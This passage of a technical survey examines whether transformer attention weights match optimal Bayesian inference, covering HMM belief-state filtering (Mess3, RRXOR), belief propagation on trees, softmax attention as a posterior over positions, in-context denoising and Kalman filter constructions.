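The MLP then turns the constrained beliefs into nearly exact ones, using only the vector at one position. It has to correct the overcounting, for example by lowering 0.926 to 0.818. This is difficult for some sequences. Swapping the 0s and 1s in 1, 1, 1, 0 changes the constrained probabilities by less than 0.008 but the exact ones by up to 0.029. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's function as a smooth nonlinear warping and do not specify its mathematical form. In the published version, they report that the later layers of models with more layers also refine the constrained beliefs.

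### Where the theory drifts

The theory fails in two places. The first is at positions 1 and 2, where the embeddings lie along the predicted line but point the opposite way. The total correction for the current token is therefore off there, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't yet understand why.

The second failure depends on the source. The intermediate fractal matches the prediction closely when a is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gets gradually worse outside this range. The paper leaves the reason for future work, but overcounting is a plausible explanation. The constrained update is a sum of separate corrections, but not the one with the lowest squared error. That sum is a linear regression of the hidden state on the past tokens, which accounts for the overlapping information in neighbouring tokens.

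With x = 0.15 and a long sequence, the regression weights shrink per lag by the following factors:

| a | Best sum | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The two are fairly close within the range where the theory works and far apart at a = 0.9. The trained model needn't follow the regression exactly, because the MLP can correct the sum afterwards, but at a = 0.6 its attention decayed at about the constrained rate.

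In Mess3, attention matches a version of the exact filter that the architecture has altered. Comparing the attention weights only with the exact filter would show a mismatch, even though the whole network predicts almost optimally.

### Negative eigenvalues need a second head

When x is above 1/3, ζ is negative. At x = 0.5, the hidden state changes at every step, so observing a 0 is evidence for state 0 now and against it one step later. With a = 0.6, the probability of state 0 goes from 0.6 to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.3. The corresponding factors on the correction are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125.

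A single head can't supply corrections that alternate in sign. If it supplies the negative corrections at odd lags, nothing supplies the positive ones at even lags. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head models predicted worse at values of x that require alternating signs, and didn't form the right belief-state geometry.

Their theory gives a solution with two heads:

$$\alpha^{(1)}_{t,s}f(v^{(1)}_s)=|\zeta|^{t-s}(p_{z_s}-\pi)\ \text{ at even lags},\qquad \alpha^{(2)}_{t,s}f(v^{(2)}_s)=-|\zeta|^{t-s}(p_{z_s}-\pi)\ \text{ at odd lags},$$

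with each head contributing nothing at the other lags. Each head's weights shrink by ζ² every two steps, or 0.25 at x = 0.5. Trained two-head models had the opposite value vectors that this requires, and their combined output alternated in sign as predicted. Across the parameter settings, one layer with two heads was enough to predict well.

Each head's attention row is less certain than the combination of the two. A softmax weight can't be exactly zero, so neither head can completely skip every second lag. If both heads attend a little to the same token, their opposite value vectors can cancel, so many pairs of attention patterns produce the same alternating sum.

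Different positive eigenvalues may also require separate heads. Simplex registered a prediction about transformers trained on two independent Mess3 sources at once. If both sources have the eigenvalue 0.7, a single head with weights proportional to 0.7 to the power of the lag should be enough. If one has 0.7 and the other 0.3, the transformer should use one head for each, because a single attention row makes both corrections decay at the same rate.

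### Tokens that are informative only together

The RRXOR process is a harder case for the constrained update. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A predictor has to work out where each group of three begins and then combine the first two bits to predict the third.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this source, whose exact filter has 36 possible belief states. A linear map recovered the geometry of these states from all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered points correlated well with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions between belief states that have the same next-token prediction.

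*Constrained Belief Updates and Geometric Structures*, a follow-up begun at a 2025 hackathon, applied the theory to RRXOR. The theory predicts that each earlier token, considered alone, contributes a correction of zero. For example, after a single 0 with no other context, the belief shifts toward the state that follows a first bit of 0 and away from the one that follows a first bit of 1. This shift disappears one step later because the second bit is random and the two states lead to the same mixture.

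A trained transformer with four layers and four heads per layer still did fairly well. The lowest possible loss was 89% of its loss, compared with the 67% that always guessing one half would give on long sequences. In most heads of the last layer, attention decayed with lag, although the theory predicts that earlier tokens contribute nothing. The researchers call these results preliminary and couldn't identify which property of the source would set the decay rate.

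The theory probably fails because it counts only each token's own evidence about the hidden state. To predict the third bit, attention has to bring the first two to the same position so that a later MLP can combine them, even though neither bit is informative alone. The RRXOR result also means that decaying attention is weak evidence for the constrained update unless the decay rate is correctly predicted.

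### A window of recent tokens

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* compares a small transformer with predictors that use only the last n tokens. The researchers looked for the smallest transformer that learned a three-state HMM with noisy emissions, and found that one layer, one head and an embedding dimension of 64 were enough.

They considered two descriptions of a window of tokens. The additive description lists the token at each position, so a linear predictor adds a contribution from each token that doesn't depend on the others. The tabular description has one entry for every possible window, so a linear predictor can assign each window any prediction. For eight positions and three possible tokens, the additive description has 24 numbers and the tabular one has 6,561.

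Linear predictions from the internal vectors were poor before attention, when each vector contained information about only the current token. After attention, they were nearly as accurate as the best additive predictor with an eight-token window.

The transformer's final outputs had a cosine similarity of about 1.0 with the tabular predictor at every window length, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Their similarity with the additive predictor fell to 0.97 for long windows. The learned map that reads predictions from the vector after attention matched the additive predictor better, with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the tabular one. As in Mess3, attention adds separate contributions, and the MLP combines them into something that isn't a sum.

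The 0.76 arises partly because a vector of 64 numbers can't hold separate linear entries for the 81 possible windows of four tokens. The additive form is also close to inevitable, because a single attention layer has to produce a sum of separate contributions if its weights depend only on lag.

A window predictor and the constrained update can be hard to tell apart. With a decay factor of 0.55, tokens six or more steps back have less than 3% of the total weight, so the update's decaying sum is nearly a six-token window. The two respond differently to noise, however, because only the constrained update's decay rate is independent of the emissions.

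The researchers trained models on three-state HMMs with 12 tokens, varying the randomness of the emissions but not of the transitions. The attention window got longer as the emissions became noisier. This is evidence against the constrained update as a general account of attention. It is only moderate evidence because the study shows raw attention patterns without fitted decay rates, and because the value vectors might offset some of the change.

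The attention window also got longer when the transitions became more random. The paper attributes this to the hidden state forgetting its past more slowly, but by the paper's definitions, more random transitions make the hidden state forget faster. Either a label or the explanation is wrong, so this result doesn't clearly support any of the accounts.

Another possible test is to run the model on longer sequences than it was trained on. The HMM transformer in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had an average entropy error of 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.0288 bits at length 50. The errors grew smoothly, with no jump at 20, and the paper takes this as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm. It is good evidence that the model did not memorize a separate computation for each position, but a window predictor whose weights depend only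 on lag could also continue past position 20 without a jump in error.

### Pre-trained language models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* also tests models that were never trained on HMM data. The models have to infer the structure of an unknown HMM from a long sequence of its tokens. For most of the 75 HMMs, their predictions approached those of the exact filter as the context grew.

The researchers looked more closely at Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, and two HMMs with four hidden states each. In the first HMM, the hidden state changed slowly (a second eigenvalue of 0.9) and the emissions were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine many tokens. In the second, the second eigenvalue was 0.5 and each token nearly identified the hidden state, so the latest token was almost enough to predict well.

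The researchers first checked whether a linear probe could recover a predictor's internal quantities from the model's vectors. They then used activation patching to test whether the model relied on these quantities. This method runs the model on one sequence, replaces part of an internal vector with information from another sequence, and measures whether the prediction moves toward the one appropriate for the second sequence.

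The two tests often gave different results. In the slowly changing HMM, a probe recovered the exact belief state well from the first few layers, but replacing the whole vector there had almost no effect on the prediction. This may be because later layers reread the earlier positions and rebuild what the patch removed. In both HMMs, probes also easily recovered predictions based only on the latest token, but patching these predictions had an effect only in the second HMM.

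Patching a four-token window predictor worked best overall among the window, latest-token and spectral predictors. The spectral predictor estimates an HMM from the frequencies of short token sequences. The researchers conclude that language models use approximations based on a finite window rather than optimal step-by-step inference. The patching results support this conclusion for these two HMMs in one model. They don't show how the attention weights are distributed, because the experiments replaced vectors in the residual stream and didn't compare attention weights with a predictor's weights.

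### Belief propagation on a tree

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) used a source whose hidden states form a binary tree, rather than a chain as in an HMM. A symbol at the root generates two children, each child generates two more, and after four generations there are 16 visible tokens. All symbols come from the same set of four, and each pair of children has only one possible parent.

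The exact inference algorithm for such a tree is belief propagation. It begins at the visible tokens and works upward, combining the evidence below each pair of children into evidence about their parent:

$$m(a)\propto\sum_{b,c}M_{abc}\,m_{\text{left}}(b)\,m_{\text{right}}(c),$$

where M_abc is the probability that a parent a has children b and c. For a visible token, m is 1 for the observed symbol and 0 for the others. A second pass works downward and brings each node the evidence from the rest of the tree. Applied to a chain, the same procedure is the forward recursion plus a backward pass, which together give smoothing.

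Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and one head per layer to fill in a masked token. These models can attend to both sides of the mask, so the task corresponds to smoothing, not filtering. The researchers could also remove the upper structure of the tree that generates the data, down to a level k. The symbols at that level are then independent given the root, so strong correlations remain only within blocks of 2⁴⁻ᵏ tokens.

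The transformers' probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation. They still correlated strongly, with more scatter, on uniformly random sequences very unlike the training data. Predicting the root, a related task, was a stricter test. Models trained on a cut-off tree and tested on the full one reached the accuracy of belief propagation for the cut-off tree, which is not optimal for the full tree. We would not expect a model that had learned another way to predict well on its training data to make the same mistakes.

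The attention maps for the masked-token task, averaged over 10,000 sequences, reflected the tree's structure. When only the root linked the tokens (k = 4), attention was nearly uniform. At k = 3 it concentrated on neighbouring tokens, and with more of the tree intact it spread over larger blocks. On the full tree, early layers attended within small blocks and later layers within larger ones, much as belief propagation combines pairs as it moves up the tree.

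To see what each layer had computed, the researchers trained small probes to identify a token's ancestors from its internal vector at that layer. On the full tree, the probes accurately recovered ancestors up to about the level corresponding to the layer, and higher ones less accurately. Probes trained on only the first and last positions gave the same ordering on the whole sequence, though with lower accuracy. This makes it less likely that the probes did the inference themselves.

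Belief propagation normally needs an upward and a downward pass, or about eight steps for this tree, while the transformer has four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show by construction that four layers can be enough if each token's vector stores extra intermediate results. Their construction needs 28 numbers per token, fewer than the 128 in the trained models. Its attention weights depend only on position, like the averaged maps, but the researchers say the construction does not exactly explain what the trained models compute.

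This comparison is less direct than the one for Mess3. Belief propagation doesn't assign a weight to each observation, so the attention maps could match only the layout of the tree, not predicted weights. Any accurate method has to combine tokens within the correlated blocks. A transformer also doesn't need one layer per level. In the root-prediction task, models with fewer than four layers also reached the best possible accuracy, and a three-layer model needed about as much data as a four-layer one.

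## When are softmax attention weights exactly the optimal weights?

In Mess3, attention matched a filter only in a form altered by the architecture. But in some estimation problems without time order, a single softmax head can compute the exact answer. Its attention weights are then optimal because each equals the probability that its position holds the relevant information.

### Softmax as a posterior over positions

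Suppose a memory holds several vectors kⱼ. Someone picks one at random, adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate, and presents the result q. The task is to estimate the chosen vector. The only unknown is its index J, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(J=j\mid q)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

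The second step expands the squared distance and drops the squared length of q, which is the same for every candidate. If the stored vectors all have the same length, the last term is also the same for all of them and cancels:

$$P(J=j\mid q)=\frac{\exp(q^{\top}k_j/\sigma^2)}{\sum_r\exp(q^{\top}k_r/\sigma^2)}.$$

This is a row of attention weights with the stored vectors as keys. The factor 1/σ², which multiplies the dot products, is the inverse temperature. With little noise it is large and nearly all the weight goes to the closest vector, while with a lot of noise the weights are almost uniform.

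For the stored vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query (0.8, 0.3), the dot products are 0.8 and 0.3. Dividing them by a noise variance of 0.25 gives scores of 3.2 and 1.2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value vectors are the stored vectors, the head outputs (0.88, 0.12), which is the conditional mean and so the optimal estimate.

The values don't have to equal the keys. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that the head computes the conditional mean of any quantity attached to the positions, as long as each value vector is the expectation of that quantity given that its position is the right one.

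*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) repeats the derivation and notes that it is not new. A closely related result holds in classification, where the class probabilities are a softmax of linear scores if each class is Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance. Standard attention divides the dot products by √dₖ, so it fits the derivation directly when the noise variance σ² equals √dₖ, which is 8 for keys with 64 coordinates. But a trained head can fit other noise variances, because its query and key matrices can multiply the scores by any factor.

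### Stored vectors of different lengths

If the second stored vector is (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), the scores become 3.2 and 2.4, and dot-product attention gives the second vector a weight of 0.31. Its true posterior probability is about 0.001, since the query is much farther from (0, 2) than from (1, 0). The two values differ because dot-product attention omits the length term, which would subtract 2 from the first score and 8 from the second.

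Chedid points out that a different prior can restore the match. If each vector's prior probability is proportional to exp(‖kⱼ‖²/2σ²), the length terms cancel and dot-product attention gives exactly the optimal weights. In the example, (0, 2) would have to be about 400 times as likely as (1, 0) before the query arrives. Such a prior exists for any set of keys, so the fact that a head has a Bayesian interpretation is weak evidence that it performs the right inference. Stronger evidence would need to include an independent reason to believe that long vectors are more common.

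A network could also supply the missing term. A linear key matrix can't compute a vector's squared length from the vector alone, but an earlier layer could compute it and write it into an additional key coordinate. A constant in the matching query coordinate can then subtract it from the score. Many transformers avoid most of the problem by rescaling vectors to a common length before attention, though learned multipliers on the coordinates can make the lengths unequal again.

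### Learned scales and noise variance

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, tested whether training finds the optimal solution. Each sequence contained 500 clean vectors with 16 coordinates and a noisy version of one further vector from the same distribution. A single attention layer, with no MLP, had to recover the clean version. The distribution changed from sequence to sequence, so the layer had to infer it from the context. The researchers used three kinds of distribution:

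- **Subspaces:** Gaussian vectors in a random 8-dimensional subspace, with variance 2 in each direction and noise variance 1.
- **Spheres:** vectors on a random 8-dimensional sphere of radius 1, with noise variance 0.1.
- **Mixtures:** eight Gaussian clusters of variance 0.02, with centres at random points on the unit sphere and noise variance 0.1.

When the clean target is no longer one of the stored vectors, the attention weights can still be a posterior, but under a prior that treats the context vectors as the only possibilities. This prior is an approximation that improves with more context. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta prove that if a sequence's clean vectors all lie on one sphere around the origin, softmax attention with inverse temperature 1/σ² converges to the optimal estimate as the context grows. Their error bound shrinks with the square root of the context length but grows exponentially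 with 1/σ², so low noise may require a much longer context.

After training, both weight matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, so two numbers describe each layer. The query–key scale acts as the inverse temperature, and the value scale multiplies the weighted average.

| Task and layer | Theory | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Subspaces, linear attention | Product of the scales 1/3 | Product 0.327 |
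| Subspaces, softmax | Product of the scales 1/3 | 0.194 × 1.607 = 0.312 |
| Spheres, softmax | Query–key 10, value 1 | Slightly different from both |
| Mixtures, softmax | Query–key 10, value 1, for very narrow clusters | Query–key 5.127, value about 1 |

In the subspace task, the best estimate projects the query onto the subspace and multiplies the result by 2/3. Linear attention, which uses the dot products themselves as weights, can compute this estimate if the product of its two scales is 1/3. The softmax layer performed about as well, but its attention weights didn't match the posterior. With a noise variance of 1, matching the posterior would require a query–key scale of 1 and a length term. The learned query–key scale was about a fifth of that, and a larger value scale compensated.

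Smart, Bietti and Sengupta explain this by noting that softmax is nearly linear when its scores are small. However, at the learned scale the scores in a typical context have a standard deviation of about 1.3, which isn't very small. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) shows that softmax attention on an infinitely long context of Gaussian vectors is exactly linear in the query at any scale. Every pair of scales with a product of 1/3 then gives the same optimal estimate, however sharp or flat the attention weights are.

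The sphere task has a similar trade-off. When Smart, Bietti and Sengupta computed the error over a grid of scales, they found a long valley of low error where a larger value scale almost fully compensated for a smaller query–key scale. The trained layer's scales fell in the same valley as the theoretical optimum. A mirror-image solution, with both scales negative, gives the most attention to the vectors least like the query, then reverses the sign of their average. Because the sphere is symmetric, the output is just as good, although a heatmap would show attention on the opposite vectors.

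For mixtures, the theoretical scale of 10 assumes that each cluster is a single point. With the actual cluster variance, the exact cluster probabilities require a scale of 1/(0.02 + 0.1), or about 8.3. The learned scale of 5.127 is well below both. Halving the scale replaces the ratio between any two weights with its square root, so weights of 0.88 and 0.12 would become 0.73 and 0.27. The layer was still in a broad region of low error.

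A learned scale is therefore an unreliable measure of the noise variance, even when the output is nearly optimal. The weights on individual vectors are even harder to determine, because many different weightings of 500 vectors with 16 coordinates give the same average. A stronger test would be to train at several noise variances and check whether the scale is proportional to 1/σ².

Other results suggest that the layers learned a general procedure. When the researchers multiplied all the vectors in the subspace task by one fixed invertible matrix, the optimal weight matrices were no longer multiples of the identity, and both linear and softmax layers learned the new form. When the context was long enough, a linear layer trained on 8-dimensional subspaces also worked on subspaces of other dimensions, with a mild loss of accuracy.

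### Finding one relevant token

When the task is to find a marked token, softmax attention weights can match the optimal weights exactly without equal lengths or a long context. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) calls this task single-location regression. A sequence consists of random vectors, and the target y is the dot product of a fixed direction v* with the vector at a random hidden position. In one version, that vector's mean is shifted along another fixed direction, k*, while the other vectors have mean zero.

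Let χₛ be the dot product of the vector at position s with k*, rescaled so that it has variance 1. The evidence for position s is the density of its vector with the shift, divided by the density without it:

$$\exp\left(\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_s-\nu/2\right),$$

where ν is the strength of the signal. The offset ν/2 is the same for every position, so the posterior over positions is a softmax of √ν χₛ. With ν = 4 and χ values of 1.5, 0 and −0.5, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If position s is the relevant one, y is the dot product of its vector with v*. The best estimate is the average of these products, weighted by the posterior, and a softmax head can compute it exactly.

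Duranthon and colleagues prove that the head reaches the lowest possible error whenever the log-odds between any two positions are proportional to the difference in their χ values. This condition also holds when the relevant position is drawn at random, with vectors that have a larger χ more likely to be chosen.

The vectors' lengths don't matter here because the test at each position compares the same two means, zero and the shifted mean. Each vector's squared length appears in both densities and cancels. If the relevant vector also had a larger variance, its squared length would no longer cancel, and a score linear in the vector would not give the optimal weights.

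Linear attention can't reach the lowest error on this task. Softmax has an advantage because its exponential can strongly favour one token and its normalization adjusts for sequences of different lengths. But the optimality result assumes the head has the right directions k* and v*. When Duranthon and colleagues analyzed training on a number of sequences proportional to the vectors' dimension, softmax still beat linear attention but no longer reached the lowest error possible with that much data.

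### What one head can't encode

Gabet and colleagues study denoising when the context is noisy too. A clean vector comes from one of several Gaussian clusters with centres mₖ and variance γ² in each coordinate, and the noise has variance ξ². The context is infinitely long, which removes sampling error. For two clusters whose centres have equal length, the best estimate from a noisy vector z is

$$\hat x=\rho\,z+(1-\rho)\sum_k P_k(z)\,m_k,$$

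where ρ = γ²/(γ² + ξ²) is the share of the variance within a cluster that isn't noise, and Pₖ(z) is the probability that z came from cluster k. The first term keeps part of the observation, and the second moves the estimate toward the likely centres.

With an inverse temperature of 1/(γ² + ξ²), the total attention on the tokens from each cluster is exactly the posterior Pₖ(z). The correct inverse temperature depends on the total variance of the noisy tokens around their centre, not on the noise variance alone. Because the posterior matches sums of attention weights, an experimenter who compared individual tokens might miss the match.

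At this scale, the head outputs

$$V\left(z+\sum_k P_k(z)\,m_k\right),$$

where V is the value matrix. The same matrix multiplies the observation and the average of the centres, although the optimal estimate needs different factors. With γ² = 1 and ξ² = 4, for example, the factors are 0.2 and 0.8. Gabet and colleagues prove that no other choice of query–key matrix solves the problem. A single head is exact only if γ² = ξ², when both factors are one half.

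Two heads are always enough in this two-cluster setting. With centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the variances above, gradient descent brought a two-head model's excess error close to zero. Copies of the input carried by residual connections can also correct the first factor. One set of weights then works for every pair of equal-length centres and every mixing proportion, because attention obtains these from the context. Purely linear attention stays above the minimum error by a fixed amount, however many layers it has.

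If the centres have different lengths, the correct score for each cluster includes an offset that depends on its centre's length. Dot-product attention can't represent this offset, for the same reason that it gave too much weight to (0, 2).

### When depth helps

Gabet and colleagues choose weights that account for the noise in the context. If a head instead uses noisy context vectors as if they were clean, its prior is too wide. Suppose the clean numbers have mean zero and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The best estimate is half the observation. A head that computes the posterior from a long noisy context would use a prior variance of 2, so its estimate would be two thirds of the observation. This raises the expected squared error from 0.50 to about 0.56.

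Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, use additional layers to correct the prior. In each layer, every token moves a small step toward a weighted average of the tokens around it, so the cloud of tokens contracts toward the clean distribution. With inverse temperature β and step size η, this takes about

$$\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2\eta}$$

layers, or 50 if β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1. A final attention step then compares the original noisy token with the refined tokens, using inverse temperature 1/σ², and outputs the posterior mean. The network needs a long-range skip connection to keep the original token for this step.

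On a mixture of two clusters, the error approached the optimum as the researchers added layers and context. They also prove that the method recovers the optimal estimate for Gaussian distributions in the limit of many tokens and a large β. The number of layers has to suit the noise, because too many layers make the tokens collapse into clusters.

Simply repeating an optimal denoising step doesn't have this benefit. Gabet and colleagues show that for two equally likely point-like clusters, repetition sends every input to the midpoint between the centres if they are at most two noise standard deviations apart. If they are farther apart, almost every input ends up at one of two fixed points, so the output loses most of the information in the observation.

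Smart and colleagues construct one possible use of depth, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. They choose the weights by hand, share them across layers, and use attention scores based on distance, which include the length term. They also assume that the noise variance is known, though it may be impossible to infer from the noisy tokens alone. For example, tokens with variance 2 could be clean data with variance 1 plus noise with variance 1, or clean data with variance 1.5 plus noise with variance 0.5.

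### Conditions for an exact match

For attention weights to equal the optimal weights in these problems, four things have to hold:

- The optimal estimate is an average over positions, weighted by the probability that each position is the relevant one.
- The log-odds between positions are linear in the query, or, if the query is fixed, in the tokens.
- The candidates have equal lengths, or their length terms cancel or enter the score in some other way.
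- If the context has to stand in for an unknown distribution, it contains enough tokens to represent that distribution.

An HMM usually violates the first condition. Many observations provide evidence about the same hidden state, so the filter has to combine them instead of selecting the relevant one. In Mess3, for example, a second 0 makes state 0 more likely than the first 0 did alone. A softmax average of two identical value vectors equals that same vector, so the average alone can't reflect the stronger evidence from two matching observations.

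Chedid emphasizes that an exact posterior over positions doesn't guarantee the best next-token prediction. The rest of the network still has to turn the conditional mean into probabilities. Suppose two positions are equally likely to be relevant, and they imply probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 for the next token. The correct prediction is their average, 0.745. If the value vectors hold log-odds instead, the head averages those with the same attention weights, and converting the result back to a probability incorrectly gives 0.91.

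## What happens in linear systems, where the Kalman filter is optimal?

The exact matches in the previous section came from problems in which a single position holds the answer. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, every past measurement carries some evidence about the hidden state, and the Kalman filter combines them with weights that researchers can compute. There is good evidence that some transformer can reproduce the filter's estimates, and that a trained transformer predicts as well as the filter. But the separate claim that a trained transformer's attention weights equal the filter's weights on past observations fails even in a two-term example.

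### A transformer built to reproduce the filter

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, choose the parameters of a one-layer transformer by hand so that its estimates stay close to the Kalman filter's. Their system is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t,$$

and the task is to estimate x_t from the measurements up to y_{t−1}. With a constant gain L, the Kalman filter does this by the recursion

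$$\hat x^{\star}_t=(A-LC)\,\hat x^{\star}_{t-1}+L\,y_{t-1}.$$

The Transformer Filter, as they call their construction, takes a pair as input at each position: a measurement and the filter's own estimate from that time. From each of the latest H pairs it computes the estimate that one Kalman step would give, and then averages these candidates:

$$\tilde x_i=(A-LC)\,\hat x_{i-1}+L\,y_{i-1},\qquad \hat x_t=\sum_{i=t-H+1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\,\tilde x_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}\propto\exp\left(-\beta\lVert\tilde x_i-\tilde x_t\rVert^2\right).$$

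Statisticians call such an average a Gaussian kernel smoother. The weight on a candidate falls as its squared distance from the latest candidate grows, and a larger β makes the kernel narrower. Dot-product scores leave out the squared lengths in this distance, so Goel and Bartlett add them by using an embedding that includes every product of two entries of the pair. For n state components and p measurement components, the size of the embedding grows as (n + p)².

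Their error bound has two parts. A candidate at distance γ from the latest one gets an attention weight of at most exp(−βγ²), so it can shift the average by at most γ exp(−βγ²). That product is small for near candidates and for distant ones, and never exceeds 1/√(2eβ). With H candidates, one step of the Transformer Filter therefore differs from an exact Kalman step by at most H/√(2eβ). Later steps multiply this error by A − LC, which shrinks it over time, so the errors can't build up without limit. To stay within ε of the Kalman filter at all times, it is enough to choose

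$$\beta\ge\frac{H^2\kappa^2}{2e\,(1-\lVert\theta\rVert)^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here θ is A − LC written in coordinates where it shrinks every vector, ‖θ‖ is the largest factor by which θ multiplies a vector's length, and κ measures how much the change of coordinates distorts distances. Halving the permitted error requires quadrupling β.

For the random walk with unit variances, L is 0.618, A − LC is 0.382 and κ is 1. With ten candidates and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound requires a β of about 4,800. At that value, a candidate 0.03 away from the latest one gets 1% as much attention. The filter's estimate typically moves by about 1 each step, so nearly all the attention goes to the latest pair.

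This happens in general as the kernel narrows, because the latest candidate is always at distance zero from itself. Suppose the last four candidates for the random walk are 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.9, latest first:

| | Latest (2.0) | One step back (1.2) | Two steps back (0.7) | Three steps back (1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Attention, β = 10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
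| Attention, β = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kalman weights on measurements | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

No row of attention weights resembles the Kalman weights. With a wide kernel, the attention weights depend on how similar the estimates are, so a candidate from three steps back can get as much weight as the latest one. The construction has no position information, so shuffling the earlier pairs would change nothing. With a narrow kernel, attention copies the result of one Kalman step. If H = 1, the Transformer Filter is exactly the Kalman filter, and its one attention weight is always 1.

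Older measurements still influence the estimate by the right amounts through the previous estimate, which the Transformer Filter receives as an input. Transformers trained only on measurements don't have this input. The construction also can't be trained in parallel, because each estimate depends on the one before it.

The proof requires only that the gain L make A − LC shrink errors over time. Goel and Bartlett point out that it therefore also covers the H∞ filter, which has the same form with a different gain. By the same argument, it would cover a poorly chosen gain that meets this condition. The construction shows that softmax need not interfere with a stable linear recursion, but it gives no reason to expect training to find the optimal one. Goel and Bartlett leave the question of what training finds to later work.

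In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) give another construction, writing the Kalman recursion as a program of multiplications, divisions, transpositions and weighted sums, each of which a transformer head can approximate. For scalar measurements, the matrix inversion in the gain reduces to a division. Their program uses 17 operations per measurement, or 680 for a sequence of 40. The transformer they trained for linear systems had 32 layers, so it can't have run this program one operation per layer.

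### Predicting as well as the Kalman filter

Studies of trained transformers usually involve a harder task than tracking one known system. Researchers train the transformer on sequences from many randomly generated systems, then test it on new systems without changing its parameters. The transformer has to infer how each new system behaves from the sequence itself, which is known as in-context learning.

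In an early study, *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), Balim, Du and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on 20,000 linear systems, each with ten hidden state components and five measured outputs, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The model received only past outputs, while the Kalman filter also had each system's exact matrices and noise variances. The model's error was higher at first but matched the filter's after about 20 steps. When the dynamics changed in the middle of a sequence, the model took about 50 steps to recover, longer than at the start, because the sequence still contained data from the old system.

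The model did better than the Kalman filter when the noise was correlated over time. The filter assumed the noise was independent, so it was no longer optimal. A filter that included the correlation in its hidden state would be a harder benchmark.

Balim and colleagues also prove that the trained model's excess error over the best transformer of the same type shrinks in proportion to 1/√(MT), up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of training systems and T is the sequence length. With enough training data, the model therefore performs nearly as well as the best such transformer, but the theorem doesn't establish how close that transformer comes to the Kalman filter.

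They report two failures. The model did worse, relative to the Kalman filter, on systems with upper-triangular transition matrices, whose powers shrink slowly and can grow at first. With the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

for example, the effect of a disturbance to the second component on the first one grows from 1 to 3.9 over nine steps before it fades. Outputs far apart in time are then strongly correlated. The error bound becomes looser for such systems, which fits the result but doesn't prove that the error has to be larger. Longer sequences might help.

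The model also did worse when the test systems had a different noise level from the training systems, especially a higher one. A Kalman filter's gain depends on the ratio of the noise variances, so multiplying both variances by the same factor leaves its weights unchanged. A model that had learned the filter as a linear rule would still work after that change, which only scales the data.

In their main experiments, Akram and Vikalo also put the system's parameters in the input. Each sequence begins with the transition matrix and noise variances. Up to 40 scalar measurements follow, each with the vector that relates it to an eight-dimensional hidden state. They compare the transformer with the Kalman filter and with three regression methods that ignore the dynamics: least squares, ridge regression and stochastic gradient descent. They measure the prediction error and the average squared difference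 between the transformer's predictions and those of each method.

The transformer was closest to the Kalman filter on systems whose transition matrix mixed the identity with a random rotation or reflection. On systems built to be stable, it resembled gradient descent when it had seen few measurements and the Kalman filter when it had seen more. Removing the noise variances from the input made little difference.

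Closeness to the Kalman filter is less informative about the algorithm than it may appear. Write K for the Kalman filter's prediction, P for the transformer's and y for the true output. Since K is the conditional mean, its error is uncorrelated with anything computed from the same input, so

$$\mathbb{E}(y-P)^2=\mathbb{E}(y-K)^2+\mathbb{E}(K-P)^2.$$

The average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the Kalman filter's therefore equals the transformer's excess error. A small difference confirms that the predictions are nearly optimal, but it isn't separate evidence that the transformer computes them as the filter does. Differences from the regression methods do add information, because those methods aren't optimal.

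The transformer failed most clearly when Akram and Vikalo withheld the transition matrix as well as the noise variances. With eight state components, its predictions were closest to those of gradient descent. With two, the same architecture came close to a Kalman filter that had all the missing parameters. The transition matrix has 64 entries in eight dimensions, more than the number of measurements in the sequence, but only four in two dimensions. Some of the gap at eight dimensions is unavoidable, since no predictor could learn the matrix precisely from so little data. Comparing the transformer with a Bayesian predictor that also had to infer the matrix would show how much.

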